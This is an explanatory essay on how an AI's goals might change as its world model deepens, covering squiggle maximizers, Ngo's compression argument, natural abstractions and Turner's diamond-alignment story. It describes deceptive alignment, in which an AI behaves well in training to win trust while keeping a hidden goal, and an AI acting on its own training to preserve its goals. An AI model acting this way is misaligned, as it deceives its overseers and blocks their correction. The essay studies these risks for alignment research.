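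An agent with such a goal would still need matter to compute with. The commenter expects it to build computronium, a hypothetical material arranged to do as much computation as possible, and to use it to influence abstract algorithms. The agent would care about physical shapes only if they made computing more efficient, so on this view it would be less likely to fill the universe with squiggles.

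Theorists have begun to write down goals of roughly this type. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* presents a formal theory in which an agent locates itself in the universe by determining which inputs its own program is running on. The theory's loss function, a score the agent tries to keep low, depends partly on the outputs of computations. In *Law without law*, Müller (2017) questions whether physics has to begin with a unique external world, and starts instead from the states of observers and the mathematics of algorithms.

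Goals about mathematics would have one advantage, since whether a program ever stops doesn't depend on what matter is made of. But to decide whether a lump of matter is running that program, an agent must match the lump's physical states to the program's steps, and under a loose enough matching rule, even a rock would count as running it. The suggestion, like the argument from definability, also gives an agent no motive to switch goals. For agents that did switch, computronium would be a means, and two of them could build it to make the same algorithms behave in opposite ways.

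A paperclip maximizer might come to build computronium by another route. If it came to think of objects as patterns of computation, it would have to decide whether simulated paperclips count. If it decided that they do, and they took fewer resources to make than steel ones, it would stop bending wire and build computers. Another maximizer with the same original goal could decide that they don't count and keep bending wire.

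## Would a mind that simplifies its beliefs end up wanting tiny repeated patterns?

A paperclip maximizer that counts simulated clips would switch from steel to computers to save resources. It could also save resources by making its steel clips smaller. Alternatively, its goal might change into a desire for some tiny, simple shape. Either way, the universe might end up full of tiny repeated objects, but an agent that only shrinks its clips keeps its original goal. The term "squiggle maximizer" covers both possibilities, though the arguments for them have little in common.

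### From paperclips to squiggles

In a March 2003 mailing list message, Yudkowsky mentioned in passing an AI that put all its intelligence into making an infinite number of paperclips. Bostrom presented a paper with his own version at a conference in Germany that summer. He probably wrote it months earlier, so the dates don't show who thought of the example first. A forum commenter had the AI model Claude search the archives of two mailing lists, and it found nothing older than the March message. Yudkowsky remembers an older one, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it.

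In Bostrom's paperclip story, the programmers make a mistake in designing the goal and the machine pursues it, which AI researchers call outer misalignment. Yudkowsky says he meant inner misalignment, in which people train an AI toward one goal and it ends up with another. A forum thread from January 2023, *What’s wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, discusses his complaint that the story is usually misunderstood. One participant explains that in Yudkowsky's version the builders wanted something more useful, but the AI happened to end up pursuing paperclips. In a 2018 tweet, Yudkowsky described a superintelligence with a utility function that looks random to humans and happens to get its "maximum utility per gram" from tiny molecular structures resembling paperclips.

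The LessWrong wiki had renamed its entry "Squiggle maximizer" by April 2023, and some readers objected. One pointed out that an AI told to make ordinary paperclips isn't a squiggle maximizer, so the new name describes a different idea. Another asked where anyone had argued that molecular squiggles were more likely than paperclips or any other outcome.

A paperclip maximizer doesn't learn more about the world and change its mind in either version. *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018) discusses whether an agent's values depend on its intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks that humans who became smarter would report different values, but that a paperclip maximizer would not. On his account, it only has to keep asking which policy leads to the most paperclips and then follow it. More intelligence gives it better answers to the same question. But an ontological crisis can leave that question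 without a definite meaning.

### The smallest thing that counts

A one-gram steel paperclip contains about 10²² atoms. If a clip of 10,000 atoms also counts as a paperclip (which depends on what makes something a paperclip), the same steel would make about 10¹⁸ of them. An agent that gets one point per clip would be very wasteful if it kept making large ones. Even if making the tiny clips took a million times as much energy per gram, the agent could make 10¹² of them with the energy needed for one ordinary clip.

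Yudkowsky gave the general version of this argument in a comment on a post by Ngo. He wrote that many different utility functions reach their highest values when the agent makes lots of small things, because each one adds a point and the agent can make more of them if each is as small as the goal allows. People do something similar when they buy cookies that cost a dollar instead of a hundred thousand dollars, which leaves them money for more fun.

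How far this argument applies depends on how an object's value under the goal changes with its size. Suppose an agent has M grams of metal and makes objects that weigh m grams each. It can make M/m of them, and if each is worth v(m), the total value is M · v(m)/m. So the agent should choose the size with the most value per gram.

| How the goal scores an object | v(m) | Best size |
|---|---|---|
| One point for anything above a minimum weight m₀ | 1 if m ≥ m₀, otherwise 0 | m₀, the smallest object that counts |
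| By weight | m | Any size |
| By the square of its weight | m² | One object containing all the metal |

The squiggle outcome belongs to the first row. A diamond maximizer that wants the greatest total weight of diamond belongs to the second, and has no reason to prefer small diamonds to large ones. An agent that wants the tallest possible tower wouldn't make small things either. Goals that count objects are easy to think of, perhaps because paperclips are the standard example, but nobody has shown that most possible goals are of this kind.

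Where the argument does apply, it implies that the products will be similar but the goals will stay as different as before. The goals needn't become simpler either, since small things can be complicated. A single molecule of hemoglobin, for example, takes far more words to describe than a moon-sized block of perfect crystal.

### Ngo's argument from compression

In July 2024, Ngo tried to give the case that the skeptical reader had asked for. He offered it as a way of putting Yudkowsky's ideas into terms that made sense to him, and didn't claim that Yudkowsky would endorse it or that he did himself. One commenter thought it didn't sound like Yudkowsky at all. The argument has three steps:

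1. As agents become more intelligent, strong forces push them to compress their representations.
2. The simplest goals to represent are decomposable and broad in scope, which makes them roughly like squiggle maximization.
3. So if the pressure to compress continues, the goals of increasingly intelligent AIs will converge toward some kind of squiggle maximization.

Ngo thinks of intelligence as the ability to find and use patterns. Someone who recognizes a cat in a grid of pixels can remember "cat", plus any unusual details, and forget the pixels. Compression software saves space in a similar way. Hutter, who devised AIXI, argued that intelligence is closely tied to compression and set up a prize for compressing text. Ngo thinks later progress in AI vindicated him, especially the success of models that learn by predicting parts of their own training data. The argument depends only on the claim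 that an intelligent agent has to compress its representations somehow, whatever method is used to train it.

A goal is decomposable, in Ngo's sense, if an agent can evaluate it by scoring many separate parts and adding up the results:

U(world) = Σᵢ u(partᵢ)

An agent could count squiggles by dividing space into tiny cubes, scoring each cube, and adding up the scores. It could not evaluate a novel this way, because the worth of the last chapter depends on the others. Decomposable goals, like counting squiggles, are simpler because the agent can ignore interactions between the parts.

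A goal is broad in scope if it has no tight limits on where it applies. An agent with the narrower goal "make as many squiggles as possible in this room" would have to know whether the doorway and the space under the floorboards belong to the room. Ngo suggests that "in our lightcone", meaning the region of space and time that we could affect, is a simpler limit because physics defines it precisely. An earlier draft used goals with no limits at all, but he changed it after Scott Garrabrant pointed out that unbounded utility functions violate conditions of rational choice. Another reader noted that even the light cone gets complicated if there are many universes. Ngo calls arguments about which goals are simpler "inherently very vague and speculative".

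Training is the most obvious obstacle to the drift. An AI that made squiggles when it should have been answering questions would earn less reward, and training would change it. Ngo replies that an AI might understand that it is in training and behave well so that people come to trust it, a strategy known as deceptive alignment. Almost any broad goal would give the AI reason to behave this way, so rewarding its behavior wouldn't favor one goal over another. But most training also includes regularization, a pressure toward simpler networks. If the AI's behavior hardly depended on its goal, regularization could simplify the goal. The AI might then drift from a fairly decent goal to squiggles without changing its behavior.

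The same reasoning can support the opposite conclusion. Ngo observes in an earlier post, *Value systematization*, that an AI with a hidden goal has to maintain both the goal and a plan for seeming helpful. If the hidden goal rarely affects what the AI does, it might be simpler for the AI to want to be helpful and drop both. Pressure toward simplicity could therefore remove the deception before simplifying the hidden goal. Which happens first depends on how networks store goals and plans, and Ngo's argument doesn't settle that.

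### Turning old values into special cases

The earlier post also describes how a simpler goal might replace a complicated one. In value systematization, an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo compares this to the history of science, in which Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. Scientists balance a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data, but an agent choosing values has no data to fit, so it balances simplicity against keeping its existing values, which Ngo calls conservatism.

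His clearest example is utilitarianism. Most utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and come to care mainly about maximizing welfare. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake may decide that it matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever a lie would do more good. This person might behave much as before in everyday life, but would act differently in a strange enough case.

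Utilitarians also disagree about what welfare is, and Ngo thinks their answers differ in how much they give up for simplicity. Some keep a list of good things, such as friendship and knowledge, which is complicated to specify. Others count the satisfaction of preferences, which removes the list but counts pointless preferences as much as good ones. Hedonic utilitarians count only pleasure. The most extreme of them would fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, even if it contained no human minds. If neuroscientists found the smallest circuit that produces pleasure, these utilitarians would want as many copies of it as possible. Ngo thinks a squiggle maximizer would have similar motives but make something even less appealing. He adds that sympathy for hedonic utilitarianism rises with intelligence, which he calls somewhat worrying evidence.

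A commenter doubted that hedonic utilitarians want what they say they want, since they still listen to complex music and raise families. Ngo agreed that few are fully committed, but found it striking that they care about hedonium at all. Another weakness of the comparison is that hedonic utilitarians cared about pleasure all along and arrived at their theory by dropping everything else. A paperclip maximizer that simplified its goal in the same way would keep some part of the old goal rather than take up an unrelated one.

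Ngo's trade-off can be written as a formula, though he doesn't do so himself. Let V₀ be the old values, V a candidate replacement, L(V) the number of bits needed to describe V, and D(V, V₀) the share of cases in which the two disagree. The agent then looks for the V that minimizes

L(V) + λ · D(V, V₀)

where λ (lambda) measures how much it cares about keeping its old values. If λ is very large, nothing changes. If λ is zero, the best choice is to want nothing, because no goal has a shorter description than an empty one. A commenter on *Value systematization* made this point when he wrote that "the simplest values are no values". Squiggles need a λ low enough to give up nearly everything the agent used to care about, but high enough to stop it from giving up everything. Scientists don't face this problem to the same degree, because a theory that predicts nothing fails against the data.

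It is also unclear how strongly intelligence pushes people to systematize. Ngo notes that people rarely try to systematize their taste in food, and that some systematize much more than others who are equally intelligent. Another commenter cited the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who asked twelve groups of people about acts that broke taboos without hurting anyone, such as a man having sex with a dead chicken before eating it. Students at the University of Pennsylvania reasoned readily from the principle that only harm is wrong, and they were the only group in which a majority (73%) tolerated the chicken story. When Haidt asked working-class adults a few blocks away why the man's act was wrong, many paused for a long time and seemed astonished that he had to ask. The groups differed in schooling and culture, so the habit of deriving everything from one principle may be learned.

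Skill can even make an agent's rules more complicated. The same commenter quoted the chess player Josh Waitzkin, who describes how a beginner learns a fixed value for each piece and later finds that a bishop's strength depends on the pawns and pieces around it. The expert's preferences have many more exceptions than the beginner's. If moral judgment develops this way, a wiser agent might have values that take longer to describe.

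### A shorter description of the same goal

The most persistent objection to Ngo's 2024 argument came from the commenter sunwillrise, who argued that Ngo was treating simplicity as a property of the goal itself, when a goal is only simple relative to an ontology. A more intelligent agent has better concepts and can describe almost everything in fewer bits, including its goal, but that doesn't mean the goal has changed.

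sunwillrise imagines an AI that has to choose a number from 1 to 10, where only the even numbers are acceptable. An AI without the concept of even numbers could store this goal in ten bits, one for each number. Once it learns the concept, it can store the shorter description "choose an even number", and the same five choices are still acceptable. Formally, let f map goals in the old ontology to goals in the new one. Then f(G) may be much shorter than G, while the old goals that f maps to f(G) still look almost exactly like G. New concepts also make new goals possible, some with very short descriptions, but sunwillrise sees no reason for the agent to search through them for the shortest.

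His example works because the list of numbers never gets longer. If the AI could later choose from 1 to 20, "choose an even number" would allow 12, which the original list didn't include. A shorter description can leave a goal unchanged among familiar options but change it among new ones, much as two descriptions of the right end of de Blanc's corridor referred to different places once the corridor grew. This supports Ngo's claim that simplification can change goals, but doesn't show that it pushes them in a particular direction. An AI that stored the rule "an even number no greater than 10" would have kept its goal by using a few more bits.

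Ngo replied with an example of a goal that has no good counterpart in the new ontology. Suppose someone who believes the Earth is flat wants to reach its edge, and then learns that the Earth is round. To keep the original goal, they have to imagine a world in which the laws of physics are wrong, the photographs from space are fakes and governments are hiding the truth. In effect, they have to keep a second ontology just to describe what they want. Ngo expects that whatever makes people simplify their beliefs will also make them drop that second ontology. They might decide that the nearest thing to reaching the edge is going into space, or reaching the poles, or exploring in some looser sense. Several old goals could turn into "going into space", so nobody could work back from the new goal to the original one.

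He thinks the same thing happens, less strongly, with concepts that are only messy. People once believed air was a basic substance, but it is about 78% nitrogen, 21% oxygen and 0.93% argon. An agent with a goal about air therefore has to decide what counts as air if the proportions are slightly off or the pressure is very different. It might change its goal to one about gas instead of settling every such case. Later it might find that "gas" is messy too, and change its goal again.

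The edge of the Earth is a strong example of a goal that has lost its object, as the missionary's has, and Ngo is right that the agent there needs a new one. Air is a much weaker example. An agent could set upper and lower limits for each of the three gases, the temperature and the pressure. Storing those ten numbers to one part in a hundred takes about seven bits each, or roughly 70 bits in total. More cases would need more rules, but a machine that can store a theory of chemistry could probably store those too. Switching to "gas" would make a tank of pure chlorine as good as a tank of air, which overrides the old goal in a case where it gave a definite answer.

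Ngo conceded much of this in a separate discussion under *Value systematization*. A commenter imagined someone who wants a particular gear to turn once a minute and then learns what the whole machine is for, and saw no reason for the preference to change. Ngo suggested that the person might come to care about whichever gear drives the piston, especially if the original gear repaired itself by replacing its atoms and it was no longer clear which gear was the original. The commenter thought that this person would only have found out what they valued all along. But Ngo agreed that an agent won't want to change a value that conflicts with none of its others, if its model is correct at the level where the value is defined. He expects systematization when the agent also values simplicity, or when its ontology is incomplete and it wants clear preferences over a wide range of situations.

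Another commenter objected that compressing what an agent perceives doesn't simplify what it wants. Let f turn an observation into a set of features, and let U score those features. The agent's goal, applied to the world, is then U∘f, much like de Blanc's translated utility function. A compressed f describes each observation with only a few features, such as "dog". But f may need millions of parameters to get from a photograph to "dog", so U∘f can be extremely complicated even when f's output is short. Ngo answered that the representation of a dog should include whatever a mind needs to use the concept, such as the features for fur, noses and barking. On that definition, "maximize dogs" isn't a short goal, and it is less clear that learning the concept of a dog compressed anything.

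### Smarter animals and crowded minds

A commenter called rif a. sauros pointed out that smarter animals seem to want more complex things, which is the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence simplified goals. A dog's goals look more complex than those of a single-celled paramecium, and a human's look more complex than a dog's. The mathematician Terence Tao probably has a more compact understanding of calculus than most people, but he also wants to prove theorems that most people can't understand. A mouse has no representation of calculus to compress. Intelligence may thus shorten each description but also add many new things to describe. Sunwillrise said that becoming wiser had made his own goals more complicated than they were in childhood.

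These comparisons don't isolate intelligence, because humans also differ from paramecia in their bodies, evolution and social lives. An engineer might also build a very intelligent machine with one short goal. Still, the comparisons count against the claim that intelligence by itself makes an agent's whole set of goals smaller.

In a second post, Ngo conceded that a mind which stored only its most compressed knowledge would be slow. All of chemistry could in principle be worked out from the Standard Model of particle physics, but a chemist who had to do so before every experiment would get nothing done. Even a superintelligence would save time by remembering ordinary facts. So he proposed replacing compression with systematicity, the extent to which a mind's representations form a hierarchy in which the simple ones at the top could be used to work out those at the bottom. He compares a compressed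 mind to a company with few employees, and a systematic one to a company with few competing factions.

His example is a park ranger who knows thousands of facts about the local animals and then learns the theory of evolution. She could forget many of the facts and work them out again when she needed them, but that would be a nuisance. She keeps them and adds the theory, so her mind contains more than it did before. The theory gives her categories for organizing the facts and helps her predict the behavior of animals she hasn't met.

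Ngo then gave two reasons to think that goals would become systematic along with beliefs. First, he sees no sharp line between the two. Wanting Y as a means to X is much like believing that Y would be good for X, and even wanting X for its own sake is much like believing that X would be good. Second, an agent with many conflicting goals will act incoherently unless it has a way to settle the conflicts, and a powerful agent will keep running into odd cases that its categories don't cover. It can decide each case arbitrarily, which will clutter its concepts, or it can look for a general principle.

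Evidence can correct a belief, though, in a way that it usually can't correct a goal. If the ranger's theory predicts that a bird will abandon its nest and the bird stays, she has a reason to revise the theory. No observation can show a paperclip maximizer that paperclips aren't worth making, unless some part of it already treats its goal as open to correction. An agent that only wants paperclips also has no conflicting goals to reconcile, since all its plans already serve one aim. The argument from conflict therefore applies much better to an AI that came out of training with a jumble of values than to an agent with a single arbitrary goal. The single-goal agent only has to settle odd cases, such as whether a bent staple counts as a paperclip, and it can add a rule for those without replacing its goal.

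### What might stop the drift

In his second post, Ngo looks for principled reasons why goals might not become as simple as possible. One is that people will try to prevent this. They can inspect a network's inner workings, train it on difficult cases, and choose designs that make such simplification less likely. Ngo finds it plausible that they will succeed, perhaps with the help of powerful AI tools. Many people who expect squiggle maximizers don't think these methods will keep working as AI approaches superintelligence.

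Ngo puts more weight on resistance from the AIs themselves. Preserving one's goals is a convergent instrumental goal, so an AI would try to stop a drift toward squiggles, even if that meant giving up some intelligence. Unlike human oversight, this resistance wouldn't weaken as the AI became more capable. Ngo calls this an intuition and says it counts mainly against squiggles, since an AI could hold on to other goals that are just as bad for humans. It led him to ask what an ideal agent would look like if keeping its existing goals were as basic as simplicity. He planned to pursue the question through a research program he calls coalitional agency.

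An AI's ability to resist simplifying its goals depends on what is doing the simplifying. If the AI itself decides whether to adopt a simpler goal, it will judge that goal by its present one and usually refuse. If a training algorithm makes the change, the AI can resist only by influencing its own training. *Value systematization* considers both possibilities. Training algorithms are known to favor simple solutions, and engineers often strengthen this tendency because it helps models handle new tasks. Engineers might also reward AIs for explaining their intentions, which could favor intentions that are quick to explain. However, training changes a network in small steps, and engineers have reason to avoid sudden shifts that make it unreliable. Ngo also expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative than people, because artificial networks have more room than brains and less need to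 save space.

A drift caused by regularization wouldn't show that a deeper understanding of the world changes what an agent wants. The same pressure would act on a network learning nothing new about physics, and engineers could reduce it. Ngo points out that his argument is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what kinds of agents are possible rather than which are likely. He thinks it would be very odd if superintelligences were as likely as humans to have goals about souls, or about phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things released. That is a good reason to expect an agent's goals to be adapted to its ontology. But a goal about paperclips can be adapted too, as long as the new ontology can still represent paperclips.

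### How likely are squiggles?

Yudkowsky attaches little importance to the size of squiggles. Commenting on Ngo's post, he wrote that an AI might just as well build giant mechanical clocks, or nickel squiggles as large as a solar system. He thinks small size is more likely than chance would suggest, for the reason illustrated by the cookies, but his case for the danger of AI requires only that what the AI builds be worthless, even to someone with very broad sympathies.

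Ngo asked Yudkowsky for rough odds that a misaligned superintelligence would mainly value small molecular squiggles. Yudkowsky answered "maybe 1:3 against", or about one chance in four, and said he had never considered the question before that day. He thought the figure might be off by one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. If that applies to the odds, an error of two orders of magnitude would put the probability anywhere from about 0.3% to 97%, which suggests he has no firm view.

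He also said it wouldn't shock him if such an AI's goals turned out far more complicated than human ones. Training might produce internal preferences much faster than evolution did, and the AI might keep a good share of them when it reflected on itself, though he thought the second step much less likely than the first. Or some detailed, accidental feature of how it first reflected on its goals might become permanent. Neither outcome fits the view that increasing intelligence drives goals toward the greatest simplicity.

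Even an AI that cared strongly about simplicity might not choose squiggles. *Value systematization* argues that a value's complexity depends on the concepts an agent already uses to predict the world, and that even a superintelligence will have concepts at many scales, as humans do. "Maximize power" or "maximize intelligence" could then be nearly as simple as a goal about molecules, and much closer to what the AI wanted before. Ngo thinks "maximize human flourishing" might not be much more complex. If the AI's world model contains a million concepts, it can specify any one of them with about 20 bits. An irregular arrangement of 10,000 atoms would take 10,000 bits even at only one bit per atom, unless the AI already had a concept for it.

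## Do ordinary concepts survive in a deeper world model?

A superintelligence that still had a concept of paperclips could keep the goal of making them with very little difficulty. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which gives some reason to expect everyday concepts to last. It holds that complicated systems can be summarized briefly, and that many different kinds of mind will learn the same summaries. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a forum essay critical of the hypothesis, describes these summaries as "relatively low-dimensional", meaning they consist of only a few numbers.

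For example, an engineer could in principle describe a running computer by tracking every electron in its chips. But she can ignore the electrons, track the voltages at various points, and still predict most of what the computer will do. She can then ignore the exact voltages too, and treat each chip as a logical circuit.

Different minds should arrive at the same summaries because most details have no lasting effect on anything else. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is going, but not how each of its hairs is moving, because noise soon drowns out any effect the hairs have. An animal with quite different aims would also benefit from tracking the cat's position and ignoring its hairs.

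### Two long runs of coin flips

A latent variable is a quantity that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines a natural latent by two conditions relating a latent variable Λ (capital lambda) to two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂.

- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
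- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits.

A coin's bias comes close to meeting both conditions. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and someone who doesn't know this flips it in two runs of 1,000. Each run will usually have between 670 and 730 heads, so either run is enough to estimate the bias. The first run also helps her predict the second. If somebody tells her the bias, the first run no longer helps, because the flips are independent of each other once the bias is known.

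The coin's bias doesn't meet both conditions perfectly. Nobody can work out a bias of exactly 70.13% from 1,000 flips, so the exact bias fails the redundancy condition. Rounding to the nearest 10% makes the bias easier to recover but weakens mediation. If a coin whose bias rounds to 70% gives unusually many heads, its bias is probably nearer 75%, so its next run will probably also have more heads than average for such coins. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting natural latents to meet the conditions only approximately.

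Their main example from physics is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. A physicist can measure it precisely from any chunk of the gas that isn't too small. Once she knows the temperature, she can learn almost nothing more about how the molecules move in one chunk by studying their detailed motion in a distant one.

### What a second model has to contain

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who explain the same observations with different latent variables. It has three assumptions:

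1. Alice and Bob divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂ in the same way.
2. They assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂.
3. Each agent's latent variable meets the mediation condition, so it fully explains how X₁ and X₂ are related.

Alice doesn't know which latent variable Bob uses, but she wants a guarantee that hers is a function of his, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could in principle work out hers. The theorem shows that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent variable is natural.

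The proof has two directions. If Alice's variable is natural, then X₁ and X₂ each determine it, so it is part of the information they share. Bob's variable has to account for all of that shared information, so it determines Alice's. For the other direction, Wentworth and Lorell point out that X₁ meets the mediation condition by itself, because anyone who already knows X₁ can't learn more from it. The same is true of X₂, so Bob could use either one as his latent variable. Alice's guarantee has to hold for both choices, so X₁ and X₂ must each determine her variable, which is the redundancy condition.

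When an agent improves its own model, Alice can stand for the agent before the change and Bob for the agent after it. De Blanc's agent, for example, wanted to keep a region at a set temperature. If its new quantum model fully explains why thermometers at opposite ends of the region agree, then the model contains the information that the agent formerly called temperature, and the agent can still tell whether the region is at the temperature it wanted.

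The theorem also allows for approximation. Let ε_med be the error in Bob's mediation condition and ε_red the error in Alice's redundancy condition, both in bits. Then the uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains for someone who knows Bob's is at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell test this on a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0% to 100%. Alice's variable is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first 1,000 flips, and Bob's is the bias. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. A second run of 1,000 flips nearly always has the same majority as the first. Given the second run, the average uncertainty about the first run's majority is only 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem therefore guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority. Most of the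 uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair, since the majority could then go either way.

### When a better model makes different predictions

The second assumption only requires Alice and Bob to agree about X₁ and X₂, and they may disagree about everything else. This matters here because an agent usually adopts a better model for its better predictions, so the old and new models' predictions will differ somewhere. A physicist who moves from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's changes her predictions about Mercury's orbit but hardly changes those about a thrown ball. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to make their concepts last. A concept that is a natural latent over things the old theory predicted correctly should carry over to any new theory that fully explains how those things are related.

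Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows mediation and redundancy to be approximate, but it requires the two agents' predictions about X₁ and X₂ to match exactly, so it doesn't cover even small differences between them. A lemma in their appendix shows that if one set of probabilities nearly matches another that has a certain structure, then it nearly has that structure too. This might allow small disagreements to count as additional error.

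The result also depends on which observations the agent chooses. A diamond maximizer might notice that two chips from the same stone are always equally hard, and use "diamond" to explain why. Learning about neutrons wouldn't change its predictions about hardness, so its new model would still contain the old distinction, and a stone made of carbon-14 would count as diamond. If it had identified diamonds by their density, a carbon-14 stone might not count, because it would be about a sixth denser. The theorem applies to each concept separately and doesn't determine which one the agent cared about. De Blanc's corridor has a similar problem, because the old and new models predict different numbers of steps to cross it. If those steps are among the observations, the theorem can't relate the old locations to the new ones.

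When a concept carries over, the information it contained survives, but the old theory of what it referred to may not. People who believed in caloric, a supposed fluid of heat, used it to explain why two thermometers in the same bath agree. Modern theory explains the same agreement without the fluid, so a goal of keeping the bath warm carries over, but a goal of collecting the fluid doesn't. By contrast, nothing the missionary observed let him check whether a soul had reached heaven, let alone in two independent ways, so he has no guarantee that any later theory will contain a counterpart to that idea.

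### Criticisms of the theory

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023, before his paper with Lorell appeared. They thought he had made conceptual progress but that important parts of the theory were missing. Wentworth accepted most of their criticisms, and the later paper answers some of them.

One criticism is that the theory measures information but doesn't account for how a mind stores it. Cryptographers believe that some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If f is such a function and never gives two inputs the same output, f(X) contains all the information in X, but nobody who has only f(X) can recover X in a reasonable time. Wentworth agreed with the criticism and said that this problem had been his main project for the previous month. The 2025 theorem has the same limitation. It can show that an agent's new model contains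 the information needed to identify a paperclip, but the agent might still be unable to extract it.

The reviewers also objected that the results depend on how one divides the world into parts. In their example, two particles lie on a line, either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. Each particle's position reveals which side the other is on, so the side is redundant information. But a physicist could describe the same system by the particles' center of mass and the distance between them. Nothing is redundant in that description, because the distance doesn't reveal the side. Wentworth replied that physics provides a strongly preferred division, since nearby things affect each other directly and distant things don't. Jenner remained doubtful, because physicists often find center-of-mass descriptions useful. The 2025 paper doesn't settle this dispute, because it assumes that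 both agents divide their observations the same way.

Earlier theorems were also limited because they only described the information that remains over infinite distances. Most concepts people care about depend on information that matters only locally. The speed of a gear, for example, matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. The error bound in the 2025 paper largely fixes this problem because it applies to any two parts of the world at any distance.

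It is less clear how many natural abstractions exist. Wentworth admitted he had been overexcited when he claimed to have nearly proved that the summaries are small. In the 2025 paper, an exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine the same quantity and are otherwise independent, and many systems have no such quantity. There might also be too many abstractions. An agent could track a gear's speed, its temperature, or any of infinitely many products of their powers. The hypothesis predicts that minds will use the first two and ignore the products. The 2025 theorem doesn't show this, because it concerns only whether one agent's variable is a function of another's.

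The reviewers also worried that nobody had run a major experiment almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. He mentioned some fairly simple checks on networks trained to read handwritten digits. Since then, other researchers have measured how closely trained networks resemble one another, and Wentworth and Lorell cite this work in support of convergence. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, puts the number of full-time workers on the theory itself at between one and ten.

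It is also hard to say what would refute the hypothesis. Its defenders claim that most minds will converge, so finding two minds with different concepts doesn't disprove it. A participant in a later discussion asked what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis if such examples didn't.

### Paperclips and odder things

Whether "paperclip" is a natural abstraction may depend on how many paperclips there are. Factories make them to a few standard designs, so each clip in a box reveals the design, and the design explains why the clips are alike. A participant in one discussion of the natural abstraction hypothesis made a similar point about trees. A tree's DNA is informative because there are many related trees, but if the Earth were destroyed and only one tree remained, most of its DNA would no longer help predict anything else. Influential agents can also make an unnatural concept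 natural by using it. A successful paperclip maximizer would do this on such a large scale that anyone predicting what a distant planet looked like would need the concept of a paperclip.

The maximizer's goal also refers to a number, and numbers fit the theory less well. A commenter pointed out that the rug, sweater and bottle on his floor are three things, but nobody could learn "three" by examining any one of them. Similarly, examining one paperclip doesn't reveal how many others exist. The maximizer can still count paperclips once it can recognize them, but the example shows that a goal can use a natural abstraction without being one.

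The theorem protects many goals with strange, gerrymandered definitions as well as goals stated in natural terms. If Bob's variable determines Alice's, it also determines anything she can calculate from hers. Suppose an agent wants gears to turn fast on even-numbered days and be hot on odd-numbered ones. As long as its new model still contains speed, temperature and dates, it can restate this goal exactly. The restatement would be longer than "make gears turn fast", which matters if something pushes the agent toward short descriptions.

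The only goals the theorem doesn't cover are those that depend on details no other part of the world reflects, such as the motion of one particular atom. A different model might not contain those details, but an agent that cared about the atom would have a reason to keep it in its model, so even these goals don't have to change. The theory therefore supports the view that arbitrary goals can last, and it gives no reason to think that an agent would replace an unnatural goal with a natural one.

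The protection is weaker for an agent powerful enough to transform its surroundings, because the theorem's error is an average. Suppose the new model leaves the old concept completely undecided in one case out of a thousand and settles the rest. The average uncertainty is then only 0.001 bits. But if the undecided cases are easy to make, as bent staples might be, an optimizer could make them common, and the old average would no longer apply.

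### An AI trained to seek diamonds

A system can have a concept without having a goal that uses it. A commenter on the diamond maximizer problem observed that GPT-4 could already describe diamond's crystal structure, optical properties and market value. He concluded that building a diamond maximizer that contains a language model would be easy, apart from inner alignment. But inner alignment is the problem of giving the system the goal of maximizing diamonds instead of some other goal.

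The Alignment Forum article *diamond maximizer* sets out the original problem, which is to specify a program that would make about as much diamond as physically possible if it ran on an unrealistically powerful computer. Alex Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, considered the easier and more practical question of whether ordinary training methods could produce an AI that cares about diamonds while it is still fairly stupid and continues to care about them when it is very intelligent. He made up a detailed story in which they do, and warned that many of the details would be wrong.

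In Turner's story, the AI first learns to predict a lot of data and to imitate people, some of whom are looking for diamonds. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, it should acquire roughly the human concept of a diamond. The trainers then put it in a robot and reward it for approaching diamonds. They also replace the diamond with other things, such as a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalize the robot for approaching those. The simplest change that would improve its behavior is to connect its existing concept of a diamond to its movements, so that it approaches nearby diamonds.

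Turner thinks this avoids the question of exactly what counts as a diamond. The AI is drawn most strongly to typical diamonds, and it can look for them without first deciding whether unusual cases count. As it learns more, it will develop concepts that no human has, and one of them might replace its concept of a diamond. He expects continued training to prevent this. Each time the AI finds a diamond by using its original concept, the reward strengthens that concept's influence on its decisions, so a new one is unlikely to replace it. Once the AI understands its own training, it will also act to protect the concept, because losing it would lead to fewer diamonds.

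Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that the training would probably produce a mixture of goals. Besides diamonds, the AI might care about things that glitter, stones cut in a particular style, or being close to a diamond. It would also pick up goals related to thinking well, such as understanding the world, because it couldn't solve difficult tasks without them. Once it could reflect on these goals, it would have to reconcile them, and the result would depend heavily on how it did so. Soares expected it to fill the universe with something that isn't diamond.

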